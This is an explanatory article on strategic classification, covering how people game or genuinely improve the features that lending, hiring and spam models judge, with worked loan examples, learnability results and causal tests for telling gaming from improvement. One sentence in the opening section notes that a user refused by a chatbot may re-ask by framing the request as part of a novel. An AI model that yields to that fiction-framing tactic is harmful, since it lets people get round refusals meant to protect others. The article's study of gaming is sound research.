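# Strategic Classification: How People Adapt to Decision Models, and How Monitors Can Tell Gaming from Genuine Change

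## What happens when people know a model is judging them?

Strategic classification is a field of computer science and economics that studies automated decisions about people who can react to them. For example, a lender might use a model to decide who gets a loan, or an agency might use one to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Applicants who know or guess how the model works have a reason to present themselves differently in the hope of a better decision. When they do, new cases look less like the past cases the model learned from, and the patterns it found become less reliable.

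In a loan application, the lender is the decision-maker and the applicant is the agent. The lender collects features, which are facts about the applicant such as income, existing debts and savings. The outcome is whether the applicant repays, and the outcome label is the lender's later record of it, "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender uses the features and labels of past loans to train a classifier, a function that takes in features and returns a predicted label. Most classifiers first produce a number, such as an 88% chance of repayment, and a cut-off turns it into an answer, such as lending at 85% or above and refusing below. The decision rule is the whole process that turns features into an answer, whether that is a large trained model or a single cut-off on income. An applicant's natural features are the ones the applicant would show if no decision depended on them.

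How people respond varies with the setting. Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that people may open extra credit accounts to raise their scores before they apply for a loan. A household just over the income limit for a welfare benefit may leave casual earnings off the form. In hiring, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human. Someone posting on a platform may misspell a word that would cause its filter to remove the post. A chatbot user whose request is refused may ask again, presenting the request as part of a novel.

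The candidates in the hiring experiments did not know how the AI would score them. They acted on a common belief that AI favours analytical traits, and that belief may well be false. So a decision rule can change people's behaviour even if they haven't read it, sometimes in ways that don't help them.

### Where the idea came from

Economists encountered this problem first. In the 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". The law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once authorities rely on it to control something.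 Goodhart later called it a humorous, throwaway line, in a passage quoted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018).

The years 1973 and 1974 brought an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust, any of which could have weakened a statistical relationship. The observation behind Goodhart's joke was that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures central banks had picked as targets. Since the other measures went through the same shocks, this suggests that targeting contributed to the breakdowns. The evidence isn't conclusive, because central banks tend to pick targets that have recently behaved unusually well, and such measures will often look worse afterwards whatever anyone does.

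*Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, credits the best-known version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's own wording is closer to machine learning because it describes a statistical regularity, and a classifier relies on a statistical regularity between features and outcome.

Robert Lucas supplied the mechanism a year later. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, worked through the trade-off that economists thought they had found between inflation and output. Suppliers who see the price of their own product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or whether all prices are rising, so they produce a little more. Output above its trend is then roughly

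b × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where b measures how strongly suppliers react. During years of steady average inflation, an economist who plots output against inflation finds a dependable upward slope. A government that takes the slope for a standing offer and raises average inflation gets nothing lasting, because expected inflation rises to match and the bracket returns to zero. The old data were accurate, and they described people who had not yet met the new policy. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

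In his essay, Lucas attributed only some of the drift in economic relationships to people adapting to policy; new technology, for example, shifts them too. He also argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when both groups understand it the same way. Most theories of strategic classification similarly assume that the decision-maker publishes the rule.

Computer scientists ran into the same problem with spam. Early filters used naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word in a message, and they worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game in which a spammer disguises a message only if getting through is worth more than the trouble of the easiest disguise that beats the filter. The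 email must also still sell the product, which limits how far the spammer can alter it. A filter designer who knows how much trouble each alteration is can work out the disguises in advance and train against them. Dalvi and colleagues also pointed out that existing methods for data that change over time did not allow the change to depend on the classifier.

The next issue was who moves first. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studies contests in which the learner picks a model and an adversary alters the data, neither knowing the other's choice. But a spammer can send test messages and see which ones arrive, so *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the learner commit to a model first and the adversary respond to it. Neither paper assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. A fraudster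 wants money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking real mail, so their goals are not exact opposites.

The conflict between a school and its applicants can be milder still. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and its best-known example. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads. But unlike a spammer, the child may be a strong candidate, in which case the school and the family want the same result. The paper models a decision-maker who publishes a rule and agents who make their best response, the change to their features that leaves them best off after accounting for the money and effort it takes. The decision-maker wants a rule that still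 classifies people correctly by the features they had before any change.

Researchers now usually place strategic classification within a broader field. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats it as one case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to.

### Three reasons the inputs move

Suppose the lender notices that this year's applicants look different from last year's. Some of them may be gaming, which means changing features to get a better decision without changing the outcome the rule is meant to predict. Podimata gives the example of a person who takes out more credit cards without becoming more creditworthy. Gaming in this sense need not be dishonest, since buying books and opening a credit account are both legal.

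Other applicants may have improved, meaning they changed their features in a way that also changed the outcome. Podimata contrasts students who switch schools to get a better class ranking with students who study harder to pass an admission threshold. Both groups are responding to the rule, but only the second has become better qualified. Telling them apart is a causal question because it depends on whether changing the feature changes the outcome.

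The data may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as rising wages, a factory closure or an aging population. This is outside drift, while change that the deployed rule causes is model-induced drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls these "intrinsic" and "performative" drift, and stresses that a single stream of data can contain both at once.

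Decisions based on a model can change outcomes even when nobody adapts to them, so gaming and improvement are not the only changes a model can cause. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra burden helps cause the default that the model predicted, even though the borrower has not tried to influence the score.

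### Two forms a shift can take

Statisticians classify shifts by what changes in the data, regardless of why. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome given those features, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, more applicants may have savings, while people with savings repay as reliably as before. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so applicants with the same features now have a different chance of repaying.

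Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each kind of shift. A model that sorts incoming patients by urgency may change who turns up without changing what their symptoms mean, which is a covariate shift. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that keeps them well. Patients with the same features then have a lower readmission rate, which is a concept shift.

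The form of a shift does not reveal its cause, as an invented example shows. A lender has 1,000 loan applicants and a single feature, whether the applicant's bank statement shows savings above some threshold. At the start, 400 applicants are above the threshold and 90% of them repay; of the other 600, 60% repay. Then 200 applicants from the lower group move above the threshold. The table gives the result for four different reasons for the move, assuming that the 200 are typical of the lower group and that the lender eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid.

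| What happened | Applicants above the threshold | Repayment among them | Repayment among the rest | Repayment overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| 200 borrow money from relatives for the day of the statement | 600 | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| 200 build up real savings and become as reliable as other savers | 600 | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| A general pay rise does the same for 200 people | 600 | 90% | 60% | 78% |
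| A one-off state payment passes through 200 accounts and is soon spent | 600 | 80% | 60% | 72% |

The features change in the same way in all four cases, with the number of apparent savers rising from 400 to 600. Repayment records separate the cases into two pairs, but not by cause. Gaming and the state payment both produce a concept shift, with repayment among apparent savers falling from 90% to 80%. Real saving and the pay rise both produce a pure covariate shift. The rule caused only one change in each pair, gaming in the first and real saving in the second. Gower-Winter and colleagues make the general point that standard drift detectors, the programs that raise an alarm when data change, do not distinguish model-induced drift from outside drift.

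A real lender would know less than the table assumes, because it sees repayment only for the people it approved, and only after months or years.

As the table shows, gaming breaks the link between repayment and the features people show, which are the only features the lender has. The link between repayment and natural features holds, since the 400 original savers still repay at 90%. Gaming is therefore not a covariate shift in the features the lender sees, although Fybish and Susnjak make it sound like one by placing the effect of strategic classification mainly in the features.

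### Why the cause matters to a monitor

A monitor is the person or system that watches a deployed rule and compares current data with a reference sample. The usual response to a shift in the data is to retrain the model on recent data. If the lender requires a repayment rate of at least 85%, retraining on the gamed data would lead it to refuse all 600 people above the threshold, because their repayment rate is now 80%. The 400 honest savers, who still repay at 90%, would be refused loans because of what the other 200 did. Checking balances over several months would serve the lender better.

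Mistaking real saving for gaming and dropping the feature would cost the lender just as much, because it would be left with only the overall repayment rate of 78% and would refuse everybody. After the state payment, the lender should wait before retraining, since a model retrained that month would learn a pattern that is about to disappear. After the pay rise or real saving, the lender can carry on as before, though savings that people built up because of the rule may shrink if the lender abandons it.

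For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In five of the seven sessions, participants said they detected shifts easily but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless change. One said that watching the numbers was simple enough, but "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

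Many of the alarms had nothing to do with people's behaviour. Faulty data was the most common failure, coming up in six of the seven sessions, so a monitor has to rule out a broken pipeline before asking about gaming. One team did this by splitting its figures by subgroup. Every subgroup had shifted, some with more false positives and others with more false negatives, which pointed to a fault inside the system. The team traced it to an outage in an upstream service. To identify changes in the outside world, teams mostly asked business analysts who happened to know about a marketing campaign or a supply problem.

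Retraining had also caused problems for the same team. As with the state payment in the table, a temporary event would affect the live system's training data, the model would adapt, and performance would fall once the event ended.

Two teams had a better tool. In a small share of cases, they recorded the model's prediction but did not act on it, so they could see what would have happened without the model. Two others said regulation or business risk ruled this out. None of the participants used researchers' formal methods for tracing a shift to its causes.

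These are participants' accounts of their practice, which Leest and colleagues did not check against dashboards or incident records. The study did not set out to examine gaming. Participants were mostly trying to separate broken data from ordinary fluctuations, and neither involves deliberate disguise.

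## How does the theory model a person's response to a rule?

In the standard model, the lender publishes its rule before applicants choose which features to show, an order of play that game theorists call a Stackelberg game. Let x stand for an applicant's natural features and x′ for the features the applicant shows. Let f(x′) be 1 if the rule approves those features and 0 if it refuses them. The applicant chooses x′ to make

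value × f(x′) − cost(x, x′)

as large as possible. Here "value" is what approval is worth to the applicant, and cost(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of showing x′ instead of x. The x′ that achieves this is the best response. Hardt and colleagues point out that it follows a simple pattern. An applicant whom the rule would approve anyway changes nothing. Any other applicant finds the cheapest features that the rule would approve and switches to them if the switch costs less than approval is worth.

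The lender wants the largest possible share of applicants for whom

f(best response to f) = true outcome.

The problem is hard because the rule appears twice in this condition. In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever rule the lender tries, but here they change with the rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes, however, that strategic moves cause errors only among unqualified agents. If someone who will repay adjusts their features and gets the loan, the lender has made the right decision.

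Most papers assume that everyone wants approval equally. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) lets the value of approval differ between people and even be negative. Its example is early COVID-19 testing, when some people wanted a test but some low-paid workers without sick leave preferred to avoid one for fear of losing income.

### A loan example

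Suppose a lender sees one score for each applicant, and true scores are uniform from 0 to 1, so any interval of length 0.1 contains 10% of applicants. Applicants with true scores of 0.6 or above repay, and the rest default. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant. Raising the score by t costs 5t and does not improve the applicant's ability to repay. A rise of 0.2 costs 5 × 0.2 = 1, the full value of approval, so nobody raises a score by more than 0.2.

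A lender who ignores gaming will set the cut-off at 0.6, because that perfectly separates past applicants who repaid from those who did not. Once the lender publishes the cut-off, an applicant at 0.5 will move up to 0.6, because the move costs 0.5 and approval is worth 1. An applicant at 0.3 will not move, because it would cost 1.5. Everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 moves up to 0.6 and is approved, so 20% of applicants get loans that they will not repay.

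Suppose the lender now publishes a cut-off of 0.8. Reaching it costs an applicant at 0.6 exactly 1, and an applicant at 0.59 slightly more, 1.05. Everyone who will repay ends up at 0.8 or higher and nobody else does, so the lender makes no errors. However, applicants who started between 0.6 and 0.8 now have to bear a cost to get the decision they deserve.

| Published cut-off | True scores of those approved | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused |
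|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 and above | 20% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 and above | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and above | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 and above | 0% | 10% |

An applicant at exactly 0.6 would neither gain nor lose by moving to 0.8. Hardt and colleagues assume that such applicants stay, and other papers assume that they move. The choice makes no difference here, because a negligible share of applicants are at exactly 0.6.

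The lender has raised the cut-off by the largest score increase that is worthwhile for an applicant. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses the same shift for rules that add up several weighted features. This shift works perfectly only if the largest worthwhile increase is the same for everyone. If it were 0.2 for half the applicants and 0.4 for the other half, the lender would need cut-offs of 0.8 and 1.0 respectively, and no single cut-off would bring errors below 10%.

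### What it costs to change a feature

When a rule uses several features, the cost function determines which of them people change. Many papers use a cost that grows with the distance between a person's natural features and the changed ones. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) studies two versions. One uses straight-line distance and suits actions that affect several features at once. The other sets a separate cost for changing each feature and suits cases where each feature needs its own action.

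The choice of cost function changes the predicted response. Suppose the score is 3a + 4b and an applicant is 5 points short. If cost equals the straight-line distance moved, the applicant raises a by 0.6 and b by 0.8, at a total cost of 1. If each feature instead has its own cost of 1 per unit, the applicant raises only b, by 1.25, because b adds more points per unit of cost. If the cost of a then falls to 0.5 per unit, the applicant raises only a. So when features have separate costs per unit, people change only the feature that adds the most points per unit of cost.

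Hardt and colleagues concentrate on separable costs, where each set of features has a price of its own and the agent pays the difference:

cost(x, x′) = max{0, g(x′) − g(x)}.

Under a separable cost, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and giving books away costs nothing. The general definition allows different price functions for the starting point and the destination. The simplest separable cost sets a fixed price per unit of each feature and adds up the total. An agent can then lower one feature and use the saving to raise another, so some moves are free. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) treats this as a source of instability.

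Where features are categories, such as the kind of job or the number of bank accounts, distance means little, so researchers draw a manipulation graph. Each point is a possible set of features, and an arrow links one point to another if an agent could make that change. In the basic version, an agent can follow only one arrow, at no cost. An applicant moves only if the rule rejects their current point and approves a point one arrow away. Podimata also describes a version that puts a cost on each arrow and adds up the costs along a path.

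### When every extra point pays

Under a cut-off rule, people either change enough to reach the cut-off or don't change at all. When the decision is an amount, such as a credit limit or a cash benefit, everyone gains a little from a slightly better score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, model this case with a linear rule and quadratic costs.

With one feature, let the rule pay β for each unit, and let a change of t cost ½Ct², where C measures how hard the feature is to change. The next small increase always earns β, while its cost, Ct, rises as t grows. The person stops when the two are equal, at t = β/C. With several features, β becomes a list of weights and C a square table, or matrix. Its diagonal gives the difficulty of changing each feature alone, and its other entries record whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder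 to change. Setting the extra gain equal to the extra cost for every feature at once gives β = C(x* − x), or

x* = x + C⁻¹β,

where x* is the best response and C⁻¹, the inverse of C, plays the part of dividing by C.

For example, suppose the weights are 1.4 and 1, and the difficulties are 4 and 32 with no interaction. The person raises the first feature by 1.4/4 = 0.35 and the second by 1/32 ≈ 0.03. The payment rises by 1.4 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.52, and the effort costs half of that, 0.26.

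Natural features do not affect the size of the move, so people with the same C all move equally far. A policymaker can then subtract 0.52 from every payment and lose no accuracy. This correction no longer works when C varies between people. Someone who finds every change ten times easier moves ten times as far and gains about 5.2, and the policymaker cannot tell which part of that person's score reflects gaming.

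Björkegren and colleagues simulated this problem with an example chosen so that standard methods would fail. The feature that mattered most for the ideal payment, with a weight of 3 against 0.1 for each of the other two, was also the easiest to change. Some people could change features ten times as easily as others. By the formula, an ordinary person raises the main feature by about 3, which adds about 9 to the payment, while a skilled gamer adds about 90 to the payment. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear rule, had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded and 3,961 when people did.

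Their strategy-robust rule instead minimises the average of

(ideal payment − β₀ − β · (x + C⁻¹β))²,

where β₀ is a fixed amount that everyone receives. This is the usual squared error, but with each person's predicted response in place of their natural features. The method cut the weight on the main feature from 3.04 to 0.50 and moved weight to a feature that was harder to change. The error after people responded was 1.94. When Björkegren and colleagues gave the method costs that were twice too high and left out the interactions, the error rose to 10.8, still far below 3,961. The robust rule did worse when nobody gamed it, with an error of 9.16, because it expects scores to be inflated and marks everyone down accordingly.

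### Finding a good rule

In the loan example, arithmetic was enough to find the best cut-off. For more complicated cases, Hardt and colleagues proved one encouraging result and one discouraging one.

If costs are separable, an efficient algorithm (one whose computing time grows moderately with the size of the problem) can learn a rule whose accuracy is as close as desired to the best that any rule could achieve against gaming. An agent who wants approval will move to the lowest-cost features that the rule approves. The lender can therefore replace a complicated rule with a simple one that approves all features at least as costly as those, and the same people will get loans. The algorithm then only has to search through cut-offs on the cost scale.

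The algorithm tries each candidate cut-off on a sample of past cases and counts the errors that cut-off would make after people had responded to it. Suppose the lender in the loan example has five past applicants. Those with scores of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.55 defaulted, and those with 0.65 and 0.90 repaid. A cut-off of 0.70 would approve anyone with a starting score of 0.50 or higher, including two defaulters. A cut-off of 0.85 would approve anyone with a starting score of 0.65 or higher and make no errors on the sample. The true best cut-off is 0.80, and a larger sample would bring the lender closer to it.

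The method works even if the true pattern would be too hard for computers to learn efficiently if nobody gamed the rule, because people's responses remove the fine detail that makes it hard. But the benchmark is the best accuracy possible under gaming, which can be low. With separable costs, the lender can sort people only by the cost of their natural features, and if that cost barely predicts repayment, even the best rule will be of little use.

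For general costs, no efficient algorithm can always come very close to the best rule unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems that seem intractable have fast solutions. This holds even if the lender knows everyone's true outcome. The proof sets the gain from approval at 2 and the cost of each move at either 1.5 or 2.5, so only the moves that cost 1.5 are worth making. Choosing whom to approve then becomes as hard as finding out whether a long logical formula can be true.

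In intermediate cases, an agent has k ways to change features, each with a separable cost, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm still works, but its running time grows roughly as the number of examples to the power k. With 1,000 examples, it takes about a million steps for k = 2 and 10¹⁵ for k = 5.

The hardness result concerns worst cases and very small margins, so it does not rule out methods that usually work. One experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* uses the same spam data as Hardt and colleagues. A standard classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered data, but its accuracy fell to about 54%, barely better than guessing, once the simulated spammers responded. Anticipating the responses during training brought accuracy back to about 80%. The simulated spammers followed the formula exactly, so the experiment tests the training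 method and not the theory of behaviour.

These methods also need a sample of natural features, collected before people began to respond. Ahmadi and colleagues show how a learner that corrects its rule after each mistake can fail without one. An unqualified applicant copies the features of a qualified one and gets approved. The learner tightens the rule, and the qualified applicant can no longer meet it. This refuses a good applicant, so the learner goes back to the earlier rule. The cycle repeats forever, even though some rule would judge everyone in the example correctly.

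### How many examples the lender needs

In ordinary classification, the number of past cases needed to learn a good rule depends on the VC dimension of the family of rules, which is the largest number of cases to which those rules can assign every possible combination of answers. Cut-offs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can approve a low scorer and refuse a higher one. Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic VC dimension, d, by counting the combinations that are possible after everyone has responded to the rule. To come within ε of the best rule in the family with probability 1 − δ, the lender needs at most about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² cases, times a constant. For linear rules on ten features, with one distance-based cost shared by everyone, d is 11, the same as without gaming. To come within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the lender then needs about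 5,600 cases, times the constant. With separable costs, d is at most 2. But if each person has a different cost function, d can be infinite with only two features, and then no number of cases guarantees a good rule.

Letting people respond to a rule can make a learnable family of rules unlearnable, even when the rules and the possible moves are simple. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) show this in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* with a family of rules on a single number. Each rule approves only scattered points, and no two rules share a point, so the VC dimension is 1. Once everyone can move up to a fixed distance, each approved point becomes an approved interval. Intervals from different rules overlap, every combination of answers becomes possible, and the family is no longer learnable. The example is artificial, and they also prove that learning remains possible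 if formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons can describe both the rules and the possible moves. This covers linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that if no agent has more than k possible moves, every learnable family of classifiers stays learnable, and the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about log k. Going from 10 possible moves to 1,000 triples that factor.

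### What fails without the assumptions

The cut-off of 0.8 was perfect because applicants knew the rule, the lender knew their costs, everyone acted rationally, and changing a score did not affect repayment. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

Suppose applicants wrongly believe the cut-off is 0.7. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 go to the trouble of raising their scores to 0.7 but are still refused. Those between 0.7 and 0.8 think they already qualify and do not try to raise their scores. The lender approves only true scores of 0.8 and above, so it refuses 20% of applicants who would have repaid. Podimata reports growing interest in agents who know only part of the rule, but no standard way to model them.

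If the lender is wrong about costs, the damage depends on where people are on the scale. Suppose that raising a score by t really costs 4t, so that people are willing to raise their scores by up to 0.25. The cut-off of 0.8 then lets in everyone who starts at 0.55 or above, and 5% of applicants are wrongly approved. The error is this small only because scores are spread evenly. If most applicants were between 0.55 and 0.6, the lender would get most decisions wrong. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves a general version of this for linear rules. However small the error in the assumed costs, there is some population for which a rule that would be perfect under those costs does no better than chance.

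They recommend choosing the rule whose worst result is least bad across all plausible costs. Suppose the lender knows only that raising a score by t costs an applicant between 4t and 10t, so the largest rise an applicant would make is between 0.1 and 0.25. A cut-off of 0.775 then limits errors to 7.5% for any cost in that range, while 0.8 could produce 10%. This works only if the true cost is within the range considered. The range may also change, and *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm whose first rule affects what it costs people to respond to its second.

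A lender could also learn people's abilities by trying out rules and watching the responses. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) assume that each agent has a different, hidden ability to change features and that one of a known list of rules is perfect. If agents can move any distance up to a personal limit, and the learner sees each agent's natural features before choosing a rule, it can discard half of the remaining rules after every mistake, so it would make about 20 mistakes with a million candidates. If the possible moves don't follow this pattern, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even when the learner sees both the natural and the changed features.

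The assumption of perfect rationality can be checked against data. In the loan example with a cut-off of 0.8, it implies that nobody scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and that 20% of applicants score exactly 0.8. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that the standard model always produces a jump and a gap like this if anyone responds at all. They also cite real data that don't fit this pattern. The distribution of American FICO credit scores from 2003 was smooth across 620, a cut-off that lenders commonly used for their best rates, though lenders also looked at other information. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but teachers had caused them by raising the scores of students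 just below. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

A rule can become unstable if even a few people do not respond to it. Suppose one applicant in ten never adjusts, and the lender eventually learns how everyone would have repaid. Under a cut-off of 0.8, the lender finds reliable people between 0.6 and 0.8 and lowers the cut-off to 0.6 to include them. The other nine in ten then start gaming the new cut-off, so the lender has to raise it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that once some randomly chosen people do not respond, no cut-off in the standard model is the best one for the data it produces. They propose a "noisy response" model instead, in which each agent responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This smooths out the jump in the overall response, restores stable rules and leads to less strict cut-offs.

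In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) draw on research into how people weigh losses and small chances to describe two ways a rule built for rational agents can go wrong. In over-defence, the lender raises the cut-off against moves that people never make. If nobody games the loan rule, a cut-off of 0.8 wrongly refuses the 20% of applicants who score between 0.6 and 0.8. In under-defence, people change their features more than the model predicts. If applicants feared refusal enough to raise their scores by 0.3, the same cut-off would wrongly approve 10% of them.

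Finally, raising a score may make someone more likely to repay. If everyone who climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes a reliable borrower, a cut-off of 0.6 is perfect, and a cut-off of 0.8 denies loans to people who could have become reliable borrowers. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that once responses can change the outcome, a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees that a lender can learn a good rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* points out that past records are not enough either, because whether people repay depends on how they respond to a rule the lender has not yet deployed.

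## When is a change gaming, and when is it genuine improvement?

In the loan example, a higher score never made anyone more likely to repay, so every change was gaming. In practice, some changes do improve the outcome. A change is genuine improvement if the feature the person changes helps cause the outcome, and gaming if the feature is only correlated with it.

This test is easier to apply with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A simplified credit score might use an applicant's income, the card balance that the bank reports once a month, and the number of credit accounts. An arrow runs from income to repayment, because people with more income can pay more easily. Arrows run from total debt to both the reported balance and repayment, because interest uses up income that could go toward repayment. Arrows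 also run from years of experience with credit to both repayment and the number of accounts. No arrow runs from the reported balance or the number of accounts to repayment.

An applicant who pays off debt lowers the reported balance and also becomes more likely to repay. An applicant who borrows from a relative for the reporting day lowers the reported balance without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who opens three new accounts increases the number of accounts without gaining experience with credit. The lender sees a better score in all three cases, so telling gaming from improvement requires knowing what the applicant did as well as which number changed.

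Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the test into a formula:

improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome if nobody had responded.

A rule encourages improvement if this number is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Because the number is an average, a rule that leads one applicant in ten to pay off debt and the other nine to open pointless accounts still counts as encouraging improvement. Responses that do harm count as gaming. Naggita's 2026 thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, gives the example of athletes who train to pass a strength test and may lose the endurance that the selector wanted.

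Past records often cannot show which way causation runs. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. Either would produce the same correlation in the company's records, but rewarding contributions raises skill only if contributing builds it.

### Can a rule encourage improvement without causal knowledge?

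Miller and colleagues argue that, except by luck, observational data alone are not enough to design a rule that encourages improvement. Suppose a method took past data and how hard each possible change is to make, and always either produced such a rule or correctly reported that none exists. It could be applied to the software company's data, with skill as the outcome and contributions as the only thing people can change. If contributing builds skill, the method would find a rule that works. If skill leads to contributions but not the reverse, it would report that no such rule exists. Either result would show which way the causation runs, and repeating the test for every link would show the direction of them all. Observational data generally can't establish those directions on their own, so no such method can work from those data alone.

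The proof assumes that wherever the causal graph has an arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average, and it concerns a method that works in every case. A lender who already knows that paying off debt frees up income has the causal knowledge it needs for that feature. Common sense about causes can be wrong, though. Miller and colleagues cite research in which rewards for punctuality apparently did not raise productivity, even though they sound like they would.

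Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, assume that the evaluator already knows what each kind of effort does, and ask whether any rule can get people to choose the right kind. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. Cheating or copying is the quickest way to raise a single mark. But matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so a student who cares about both does better to study.

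The weights have to be balanced for the student to choose studying over cheating. If the marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, more than an hour of study. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes split between them would raise the marks as much as an hour of study, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study.

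Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same substitution test works for any number of actions and features. An evaluator can encourage a kind of effort exactly when no mix of other efforts matches its effect on every feature in less time. If some rule that rewards higher feature values can encourage it, a weighted sum of the features can too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies the same question for pass-or-fail rules on a causal graph and finds that a suitable rule can be difficult to compute.

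The teacher in this example knows how many points each hour of effort earns and which efforts count as learning. Miller and colleagues point out that this is causal knowledge, so the two results do not conflict.

### Learning causes by changing the rule

A decision-maker who doesn't know which changes improve outcomes can find out by experiment. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) note that each new rule prompts people to change their features, and the decision-maker can then learn from the outcomes what those changes did. Their example is a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, often because they are parents, but buying a minivan makes nobody safer. Buying a car adds 2 units of defensive driving, because owners want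 to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 unit of safety by helping people understand riders, but takes away 2 by making them more reckless.

The insurer first records average safety with no reward for anything. It then rewards one feature at a time and records how average safety changes. In this example, safety rises by 2 when the insurer rewards car ownership, stays the same when it rewards minivan ownership, and falls by 1 when it rewards motorcycle licences. The best rule of a given overall size therefore weights car ownership, minivan ownership and motorcycle licences in the proportions 2, 0 and −1. The method needs one more trial than there are features, and the insurer can run the trials at the same time on separate groups of customers.

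The example also shows that the effect of rewarding a feature depends on everything the rewarded action changes, so sorting features into causal and non-causal ones is not enough. Knowing how to ride a motorcycle makes a driver safer, but rewarding it does harm. Rewarding car ownership helps, even though owning a car does not by itself make anyone safer, because buying a car changes how people drive.

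Miller and colleagues give a similar example in which a rule rewards only a feature that does not cause the outcome, such as a test score, which reflects skill without producing it. Suppose each point on the test is worth one unit of effort, and raising skill by a and the score by b takes ½(a² − ab + 1.25b²) units. The term −ab makes it easier to raise both together, so people raise their skill by 0.5 and their score by 1. Without that term, they would raise only the score.

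Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that the insurer's predictions get worse during the trials and that the method suits outcomes that arrive quickly. The method also needs outcomes for everyone in each trial, and a lender doesn't have them for the people it refused.

### Models in which people can do both

In models from 2025 and 2026, people can game, improve, or do both. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that gaming takes less effort, that improvement usually raises a score by more, and that the effects of both are uncertain.

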